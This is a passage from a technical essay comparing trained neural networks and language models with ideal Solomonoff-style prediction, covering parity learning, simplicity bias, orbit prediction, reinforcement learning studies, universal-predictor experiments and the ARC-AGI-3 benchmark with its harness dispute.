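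Learning parity from final labels alone meets one condition for a barrier of principle if "the method" means gradient descent from random weights. With 50 hidden bits among 100, there are about $10^{29}$ possible sets, so adding computation won't solve the problem. But training on intermediate labels is an ordinary extension of the method, and so is letting a model run code, which can solve the problem with a few lines of Gaussian elimination. People can't find the hidden set by looking at the strings either. The result is more worrying as a model of research in which nobody can supply the intermediate steps and a nearly correct idea looks no better than a wrong one. Human researchers also struggle with such problems, though they may be better at inventing intermediate goals.

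### Whether training favours simple programs

The parity rule is a short program that gradient descent rarely finds, so training can't favour rules strictly by program length. It might still do so roughly on more typical problems, which would help explain why networks generalise at all.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), using functions that give a yes or no answer for each string of seven bits. There are 128 such strings, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They gave untrained networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. Simple functions appeared again and again, whereas the same function would almost never appear twice if all were equally likely. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated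 with a compression algorithm.

Solomonoff's prior has the same form. Complex functions exponentially outnumber simple ones, and the untrained networks' preference for simple functions was about strong enough to cancel this out. Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on some of the strings and tested them on the rest. They predicted the trained networks' errors well by combining the untrained networks' preference with how well functions fit the data. Networks whose initial weights had a much wider spread had a weaker preference for simple functions. They could still fit the training data, but they generalised worse.

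Ebtekar and colleagues describe one possible cause. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A method that picked at random among the settings that fit the data would therefore tend to find a fairly simple function, and random searches of this kind do generalise well. But a small network isn't the same as a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the preference extends to all short programs, and what it implies for the training methods used in practice.

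The evidence suggests that small networks tend to learn solutions that are simple in some ways, though the parity experiments show exceptions. We can't tell from this evidence whether a large model will find the simplest account of something complicated, such as the motion of the planets.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with about 109 million weights on simulated orbits to predict a planet's next position from its earlier ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it had not trained on. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on the planet, which should have been a small step if it had learned Newtonian mechanics.

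The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers also used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance, but the program found complicated formulas that made no physical sense and that differed between samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered the correct law when applied to a simple learner that had access to the true state of each system.

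This falls short of the ideal. The bound for experienced learners depends on how much new information a task requires. After seeing millions of orbits, an ideal learner should have a short description of the force, so it should need few examples. The model had apparently learned to predict positions in a way that helped little with other tasks.

A fair reply is that Kepler also predicted planetary positions without a law of gravitation. He described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough for one planet around one star. The training loss measured only how well the model predicted the next position, so a model could do almost perfectly by fitting curves and ignoring the force.

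*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) supported this reply with modified transformers. Liu and colleagues represented positions as continuous numbers instead of the separate symbols Vafa and colleagues had used, and they added noise to the training inputs. The model then learned to fit ellipses. When they also gave it only the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit and developed internal quantities that matched Newtonian forces.

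Modest changes to the design and training removed the failure in the orbit experiment, so it is hard to see the experiment as evidence of a fundamental barrier. It is still evidence of a practical difficulty, because low loss on one task didn't produce knowledge that transferred to a closely related one. The researchers who fixed the problem also knew what the model was supposed to find, whereas scientists studying something new would not know which restriction to impose.

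### The same picture with different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two networks with the same outputs can differ in how well they are organised. It covers small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing which random variants to keep. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

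The two networks produced nearly identical images but worked differently inside. In the skull network from Picbreeder, separate parts handled recognisable features, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye while the face stayed symmetrical. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. That network had in effect drawn each half of the picture separately, even though the halves looked alike. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, and suggest that if large models share it, they may generalise, create and keep learning less well than one would expect from their scores.

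The comparison is suggestive but narrow. A network that has to reproduce one picture gains nothing from encoding the fact that faces are symmetrical, whereas a language model has to use the same facts in millions of contexts, which should favour shared structure. Visitors to Picbreeder also kept pictures that led to interesting variants, so they indirectly selected for networks that were easy to modify. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. They compared ways of reaching a solution, and one of the better solutions had the same form as the worse one, so networks of this kind can hold well-organised representations. It remains unclear how hard it is to get gradient descent to produce them.

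### Whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions

Reinforcement learning on final answers brings back the difficulty of learning parity without intermediate labels. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts and makes a thousand attempts per update will get its first useful signal after about a thousand updates.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, for base models and for the same models after reinforcement learning. A made-up example with two problems shows how the model that scores higher can depend on $k$.

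| Model | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | almost 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In tests on mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models repeatedly did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Training on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve. This fits the theory of intermediate steps, because the stronger model supplies steps that the weaker one would rarely find.

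Critics first questioned the measure, because many of the problems have short numerical answers, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on several benchmarks at every number of attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning in the base models' successes on hard problems, so lucky guesses probably explain only part of the effect. Lucky guesses are also less likely in programming, where a program has to pass many tests.

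Other critics trained for longer or gave more informative rewards. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reported that after more than 2,000 updates on a wide range of problems, a small model could solve some kinds of puzzle that its base model failed however often it tried. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose programming problems that the base model never solved in 128 attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions gave no progress, so they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding complete solutions. After a long period of almost no success, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%, much as it did in the parity experiments of Barak and colleagues.

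Failing 128 times doesn't show that a model could never succeed. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. Failures across a whole family of problems are stronger evidence, but they also only put an upper limit on the success rate. A language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, so in principle it could sample any solution. But a 1,000-token solution with a probability of one half per token has a total probability of $2^{-1000}$, which is effectively zero. The two sides therefore disagree about how quickly training can raise such probabilities.

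In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied this with artificial problems, controlling everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning improved results even when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, but only on problems slightly harder than those it had already mastered. It added little to what the model could solve when the problems were already easy or far out of reach. Yue and colleagues and their critics used different problems and different amounts of training, so both sets of results can be right.

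That makes the supply of suitable problems important. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026), Sundaram, Quan and colleagues started with mathematics problems that a model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. One copy of the model wrote practice problems for another, and was rewarded when the second copy improved on the hard ones. The second copy made progress where direct training had stalled. Well-posed practice problems mattered more than correct answers to them, which suggests that a model can sometimes write problems that help it learn to solve ones it can't yet solve.

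These findings count against the strong claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing abilities. But each success required substantial help, in the form of partial credit, graded problems or a way to measure improvement on the final goal. A programmer can usually supply these. In a new science, a research group might work for years before it learns whether an idea was any good, and there may be no tests to pass along the way. None of these experiments tested whether models could find useful intermediate goals in that situation. If they could not, while skilled people could, more attempts of the same kind would not close the gap.

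## Measuring networks against the ideal predictor

The parity and orbit experiments showed networks failing to find solutions that people already knew. Researchers can't measure a network's shortfall in bits on ordinary text, so they have trained networks on artificial sources for which they can calculate the best prediction, or at least put a limit on it.

### Training on the output of random programs

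In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs. Perfect training on such data would produce a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction.

Their programming language has only seven instructions, which act on a row of 200 memory cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 16 and starts at 0. Two instructions move to a neighbouring cell, two add or subtract 1, and a full stop prints the current number. A pair of square brackets marks a loop that repeats until the current number is 0. For example, the program

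`+[.+.-]`

sets the first cell to 1, then prints it, adds 1, prints again, subtracts 1 and returns to the start of the loop. It prints 1, 2, 1, 2 forever. If each instruction is a random choice among the seven, this program turns up about once in $7^7$, or 820,000, draws.

The researchers cut each program off after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. They also ignored unmatched brackets, so that every string of instructions was a valid program.

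Only about one in 5,000 of the programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues later raised the share to one in 40 by adjusting the probabilities of the instructions to imitate those rarer programs. They also proved that, under mild conditions, such a change leaves the mixture universal. But they had trained the networks in their reported results on the original programs.

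The networks tested were recurrent networks, LSTMs, recurrent networks with an external stack or tape, and transformers, each in three sizes. The largest transformer had only six layers. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols.

### Sources with a known best prediction

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on simpler data, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on the last few symbols. The number of symbols that matter can vary. For example, the probability might depend only on the last symbol when that symbol is 0, but on the last two when it is 1. The learner is not given the rule or the probabilities.

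The researchers measured each network's expected regret against the true source, summed over the sequence. Even the best learner has some regret, because it has to learn the rule from the data. A network's shortfall is its regret minus the best learner's.

An algorithm called context tree weighting calculates the best learner's predictions exactly. It averages over every possible rule up to a maximum depth, which was 24 here. There are far too many such rules to list, but a shortcut makes the sum easy. Let $s$ be a context, meaning a particular run of recent symbols, and consider only the symbols that came straight after $s$. Their probability is

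$$P(s)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{coin}}(s)+\tfrac12\,P(0s)\,P(1s)$$

The first term applies if one coin of unknown bias produced all these symbols. The second applies if the source also depends on the symbol one step further back, so it treats the two resulting contexts separately.

Suppose the learner sees the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, in which each symbol depends at most on the one before it. By convention, a 0 precedes the sequence. With a single coin, the sequence has a probability of about 0.005. With two coins, one used after a 0 and the other after a 1, the probability is about 0.098. The learner therefore assigns 95% probability to the two-coin model and predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.86.

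The large transformer matched this optimum on 6,000 new sequences, and the large LSTM came close. In the example that Grau-Moya and colleagues plot, the transformer's predictions are almost indistinguishable from the algorithm's. Larger networks of every type had lower regret. So gradient descent can produce a network that behaves like a Bayesian average over an enormous number of hypotheses, and researchers can check this to within a fraction of a bit.

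The result held only up to the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers did badly and the LSTMs did much better. The best way to predict the 300th symbol is the same as the best way to predict the 200th, so the transformers had not learned the algorithm in general form. A test that stopped at 256 symbols would have shown no shortfall.

### Formal languages and random programs

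Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained single networks on all 15 of the tasks that Delétang and colleagues had used, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. The networks had to work out the task from several solved examples in each sequence. The large transformer did best by a clear margin. Transformers had solved only two of the tasks in the earlier study, but that study tested them on longer sequences than it trained them on. When Grau-Moya and colleagues lengthened their test sequences, the transformers failed again.

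Nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's loss on random programs, so the researchers used an upper limit: at most $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each instruction in the program that produced the output. For the program that prints 1, 2, 1, 2, the limit is about 20 bits. All the networks did better than the limit on average, and the larger ones did best. The output of longer programs was harder to predict.

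Beating the limit is a weaker achievement than matching the optimum. Suppose a random program of 100 instructions prints only 1s. The limit is then 281 bits, but the four instructions `+[.]` print the same thing, so the ideal predictor loses at most 11 bits. A network that lost 50 bits would beat the limit and still lose more than four times as much as the ideal. Grau-Moya and colleagues removed obvious waste from the programs, such as an addition followed immediately by a subtraction, but they still describe the limit as loose. They also note, in the networks' favour, that the limit relies on the program itself, which the networks never saw.

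If the networks had learned something universal, it should have helped them with other data. The transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than chance on the formal-language tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the sources in which each symbol depends on the previous few. But the baseline in both cases was random guessing, which is easy to beat.

### Random data as practice for real data

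In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Bloem tried the same idea on real text. He replaced the random programs with small recurrent networks with random weights. These networks turn noise into output with some structure, such as recurring characters. Some of the output then passes through another random network, which adds more structure. Bloem proved that, with a suitable set of networks, more rounds bring the data closer to the universal mixture, though the guarantee weakens exponentially with each round.

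Bloem's transformers were trained on about 20 million of these sequences and no text. They still predicted Wikipedia articles, a German book and program code better than a simple statistical model that learned from the same 512 characters of context and based each prediction on at most the last five. Larger transformers did better. However, the simple model predicted better than the transformers on most of his artificial tests.

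One of those tests has an exactly known optimum. Each block of its data is six random bits followed by the same six bits in reverse. Half of the symbols are random and the other half follow from them, so the best possible loss is 0.5 bits per symbol. A learner that misses this pattern loses 1 bit per symbol. Bloem reports that his model did not solve this task, although a very short program can, and that a universal model should have no problem with it. The model's score on Wikipedia looked like a success, so those results alone would not have revealed this weakness.

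Bloem also continued training one of his models on real data. It reached a given level of performance about a million sequences sooner than the same network starting from random weights, and both ended at a similar level. The comparison doesn't count the 20 million artificial sequences used in pretraining, which he justifies because one pretrained model can serve many later uses.

Few random programs produce useful training data. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, therefore trained a second network to write the programs. They first considered rewarding this generator for outputs that the learner predicted poorly, but a program can always make its output harder to predict by adding random symbols. They settled on rewarding outputs that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they had recently been moving. This gives little reward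 for noise, which pushes the weights in no consistent direction, or for material the learner already predicts well, which hardly moves them.

The generator found programs that printed recognisable mathematics, including the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. Purely random programs would probably have needed more than 53,000 rounds to print that sequence. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones.

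The learners improved steadily at predicting text, images, sound and code as computation grew, even though they were not trained on any natural data. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the usual scaling law, in which the loss falls towards a floor. The table uses their exponents to show the share of the loss above that floor that a tenfold increase in computation removes. It also includes published results for networks trained on natural data.

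| Data | Self-play | Training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Small images, in two encodings | 14% and 28% | 14–21% |
| 8-bit audio | 45% | 24–28% |
| Formal proofs | 26% | 32% |
| C code | 23% | 32% |
| DNA | 63% | 2–13% |

These rates don't measure how high the floor is. It must be higher for self-play, because practice with random programs can't teach a network the name of a river or the spelling of a word. Cowsik and colleagues call such facts contingent information and distinguish them from patterns that occur in almost any data, like copying and nesting. They cautiously suggest that learning these general patterns may account for much of what larger training runs on natural data achieve.

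They also used the loss on some web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about natural data did reach the training. None of their networks had more than 25 million weights, so they don't know whether the trend continues in large ones.

Learners trained on purely random programs, the recipe the theory suggests, improved much more slowly than those with a generator. Learners trained on artificial grammars did better than those trained by self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. A narrower prior can therefore do better on data it fits, as one would expect when experience and computation are limited.

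After self-play, the network converged faster on natural data. It needed 320 million symbols of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million symbols of image data instead of 588 million. By the end of training, most of the difference in loss had disappeared. This fits the regret theorem, in which a better prior saves only a fixed number of bits.

### A better solution that training misses

One can also measure a shortfall by building a good network by hand and seeing whether training finds anything equally good. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, did this with a score called description length. It counts the bits needed to send someone the network's weights $h$ and then the correct labels $Y$ for inputs $X$ that they already have:

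$$L(h)=-\log_2\alpha(h)-\log_2 p(Y\mid X;h)$$

The prior $\alpha$ determines how many bits it takes to describe each setting of the weights. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no labels that follow a rule but look random. A network that guesses needs almost no bits for its weights, but encoding the labels then takes 10,000 bits. A network that has memorised the labels needs about 10,000 bits for its weights. If 500 bits are enough to describe weights that carry out the rule, that network has by far the best score.

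The result depends on the prior. A poorly chosen prior might assign a million bits to the weights that carry out the rule, simply because there are so many of them. Shaw and colleagues proved that some priors for transformers avoid this problem. As the limits on the network's size and running time grow, the best score under such a prior comes within a constant of the best that any two-part method of this kind can achieve, for any data. The proof sets up a transformer as an interpreter that runs a program stored in its prompt, and counts only the program's length as the bits for the weights that carry out the rule.

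They then built a version of the score that gradient descent can optimise and tested it on an algorithmic task for which they had constructed a solution by hand. The score favoured this solution, which also generalised well. But standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find a solution of this kind.

This experiment separates causes of failure that usually occur together. The network could represent the solution, which scored better on the training objective than what training found, so the search was at fault. The parity results also point to a failure of search. However, this experiment covers only one task, and a different starting point or search method might succeed. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes the lowest possible score, which training may never reach, and that its constant may be large compared with a real dataset.

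### Language models on artificial sources

None of these networks was an ordinary language model. In a one-week project in 2025, a theoretical computer scientist tested some ordinary language models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 family (2019), on the outputs of random programs. The test used 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s from a version of the program sampler that Grau-Moya and colleagues had published. The models had trained on web text, so they had to pick up each pattern from the sequence itself.

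They did almost as well as a transformer trained specifically on such sequences, and far better than statistical models that predict from the last few symbols. But the specially trained transformer was not a strong baseline, because it had trained for only 52,000 steps, about a tenth as long as the original networks.

Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones. One possible reason is that a larger model is more strongly biased toward text and takes longer to adapt to other data. The larger models seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences, which would fit this explanation, but most sequences were short. The result shows that these models can handle more than text. It doesn't show that they average over programs, because any method that is good at spotting simple patterns would also do well.

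A more specific test asks whether in-context learning follows the rules of probability that a Bayesian learner has to obey. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes proposed one in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), for data whose order carries no information. Suppose a learner has seen three heads in four tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. It now imagines that toss, using its own prediction. If the coin lands heads, it will raise its probability to 5/7, and if tails, lower it to 4/7. On average,

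$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac23$$

so imagined data do not change its expectation. This is called the martingale property. A learner that would move to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails fails the test, because its average rises to 0.73. It could become more confident merely by listening to itself.

Falck and colleagues found that the language models they tested violated this property. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink as it should with more data. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

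That conclusion depends on the assumption that order carries no information. The three-hypothesis learner from the first section is perfectly Bayesian, but it would fail the test badly. After 1, 0, 1, 0, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the next symbol being 1 but only 0.1 to the one after that being 1, because it gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the sequence alternates. Solomonoff induction also includes hypotheses in which order matters. A language model might fail for a similar reason, since the lists that people write are rarely random. Still, given a long run of independent data, a good learner should eventually learn that order doesn't matter. The violations are therefore evidence of a shortfall, but they don't show that the models do no Bayesian learning at all.

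*SuperARC*, the benchmark by Hector Zenil and colleagues, tests language models more broadly, using tasks produced at chosen levels of complexity. Models must continue sequences and find short programs that generate them. Correct answers reached by copying the data earn less credit. Zenil and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer versions of the leading models made only fragile, incremental progress. A method that combines neural networks with explicit programs did better in a small trial on short binary sequences.

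Short sequences are an awkward basis for such a comparison because which continuation is simplest can depend on the choice of programming language. The winning method is also based on the same theory of complexity as the test. The benchmark is better for showing that a model misses a particular short rule than for ranking general intelligence, and its results for 2025 models may not hold for those of late 2026.

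### A claimed proof for language models

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei say they can prove the connection to the ideal predictor. They argue that training approximates Solomonoff's prior, because lowering the loss amounts to shortening a program, and that predicting the next fragment of text is then approximate Solomonoff induction.

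The link between loss and program length is sound. Suppose a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each and loses 2 bits per fragment on 10 billion fragments of text. Someone could write a program that contains the network and a compressed copy of the text, and that prints the text when it runs. Ignoring a small amount of extra code, its length in billions of bits would be

$$16+2\times10=36$$

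If further training reduces the loss to 1.8 bits, the program shrinks to 34 billion bits. Training therefore lowers an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss.

But such a limit can't show that the network is close to the ideal, because a much shorter program may exist. An ordinary file compressor also yields a program that prints the text, and improving the compressor shortens that program, yet few people would say that the compressor carries out Solomonoff induction. To conclude that the network's program is nearly as short as possible, one has to assume that the network can represent a nearly optimal predictor and that training finds it. The experiments with artificial sources test those assumptions, and Shaw and colleagues found a case where training fails to find such a predictor.

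Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, similarly treats accounts like Wan and Mei's as a reason to compare networks with the ideal predictor, but not as proof that any deployed model is close to it. A low loss on unrelated text doesn't prove this either.

### From artificial sources to frontier models

The experiments show that researchers can detect a network's shortfall when they know the best prediction, and that small networks can nearly eliminate this shortfall on some broad classes of source. This is evidence against the claim that networks trained by gradient descent cannot do Bayesian learning. It is much weaker evidence about a frontier model, because the best predictions for its data are unknown and the data contain many sources far more complex than any in these tests.

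Even if someone could show that a frontier model's average shortfall was tiny, the model might still fail badly on a rare source. Suwandi extends work by Li and Teng that states how large such failures can be. Let $\eta$ be the average shortfall in bits per training sequence, and $w$ the share of a particular source in the ideal's prior. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which an agent's own choices make any situation more common than it was in training. On that source, the squared differences between the network's predictions and the ideal's, added up over a whole sequence, are at most

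$$0.69\times\frac{\kappa\,\eta}{w}$$

If a network only predicts, so that $\kappa=1$, and its average shortfall is 0.01 bits, the limit for a source that makes up a tenth of the prior is 0.07, which guarantees excellent predictions. For a source with a share of one in a million, the limit is about 6,900. The total can't exceed 512 in a sequence of 256 symbols, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Li and Teng proved that errors of this order do occur for infinitely many sources within a single universal mixture, so the large limit isn't just a weakness of the proof.

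An agent's choices can make the problem worse. Suppose the people who recorded the training data pulled a certain lever once in 1,000 attempts, and the agent pulls it every time. Then $\kappa$ is at least 1,000, and even for the source with a tenth of the prior, the limit rises from 0.07 to about 70. The rarity of an action and the rarity of a source don't always multiply. As long as the agent's observations fit common and rare sources equally well, the ideal predictor makes the same predictions for all of them, so a source's rarity doesn't make the problem any worse. But Suwandi proves that the full product is sometimes unavoidable.

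A planner is also likely to seek out such cases. It chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, and if training rarely covered that action, the prediction may be high only because it is wrong. A network could therefore match the best predictor almost perfectly on recorded data and still mislead an agent that relies on it. Researchers can test for this by letting the agent act and scoring the network's predictions in the situations the agent chooses.

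## Learning unfamiliar environments from little experience

An agent that chooses its own actions will reach situations that its training hardly covered, and it has to learn about them as it goes. AIXI keeps learning as it acts, whereas a language model with fixed weights can learn about a new situation only from the text in its context window.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, designed a series of tests to expose this shortfall. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. The Legg-Hutter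 measure only adds up rewards, so an agent with the rules of a game built in scores at least as well on that game as one that had to discover them.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest of them. The puzzles require basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, but no specialist knowledge. People take about 30 seconds on average.

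Language models that answered at once did badly, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) they still do. Models that reason before answering began to succeed in late 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for pure language models and single digits for reasoning models, and said its tests exposed gaps that scaling up alone would not close. By November 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 95.8%.

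The foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. A model trained this way needs to learn little from the few examples in each puzzle. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes a passage of Gemini 3's reasoning in which the model correctly read the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor its colour code.

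### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The pictures contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each level combines what the player learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

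To keep the games different from each other, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were too similar. This is a practical use of Kolmogorov complexity, and it limits how much a solution to one game can help with another. Official scores come from 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish.

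The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the middle player among the people who completed a level took $h$ actions, and the AI took $a$, then the AI's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more. The table follows an imaginary AI through a game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI's actions | Level score |
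|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 25 | 100 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | not completed | 0% |

Its score for the game is about 11%, although it completed three of the five levels. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, so the score measures how much experience the AI needed and ignores computation, much as comparisons with ideal agents do. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers hoped this scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

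Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. This is the sense in which people can solve 100% of the games, but many people failed at particular games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average human tester would score 48%.

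Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, in the foundation's April revision of its launch results. For comparison, an AI that completed only the first of five levels in every game, and took four times as many actions as people, would score about 0.4%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, to 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

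### What the harness remembers

A model plays a game through a program called a harness, which sends it each picture, passes its chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play it can see at the next move. A harness can also contain strategies that its designers worked out themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, while on another game it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation therefore used the same plain setup for every model's official score.

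OpenAI objected to that setup in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 pictures at most. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material (a step called compaction) instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

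According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that a standardised test without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. When GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, the foundation published its scores under two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

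| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness affected the score far more than changing the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of earlier play probably accounts for much of the gain. TNW also warns against the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, which compares GPT-5.6 Sol in one harness with Astra in the other. In the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

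ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, because the harness provides all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down. OpenAI concludes that tests should use the same settings as its products. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with human learning, since the human testers remembered the game without writing anything down. The Standard score also has practical value, because it measures whether a model can recognise what it will need later and record it.

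With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's list for November 2026 has GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to the adapter result, so these scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%. Some models remain far behind. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on the games, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0% and 0.42%. Evidently, a model that can find a rule in examples chosen by someone else can't always discover one by acting.

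### How much the result proves

Before the scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in them would represent real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported. In a statement that OpenAI published, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, later called Astra a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns to solve new environments. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

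Developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones, so practice would have to carry over to new rules. Such practice is still a form of learning from experience, but it would make the result weaker evidence about environments that don't resemble games.

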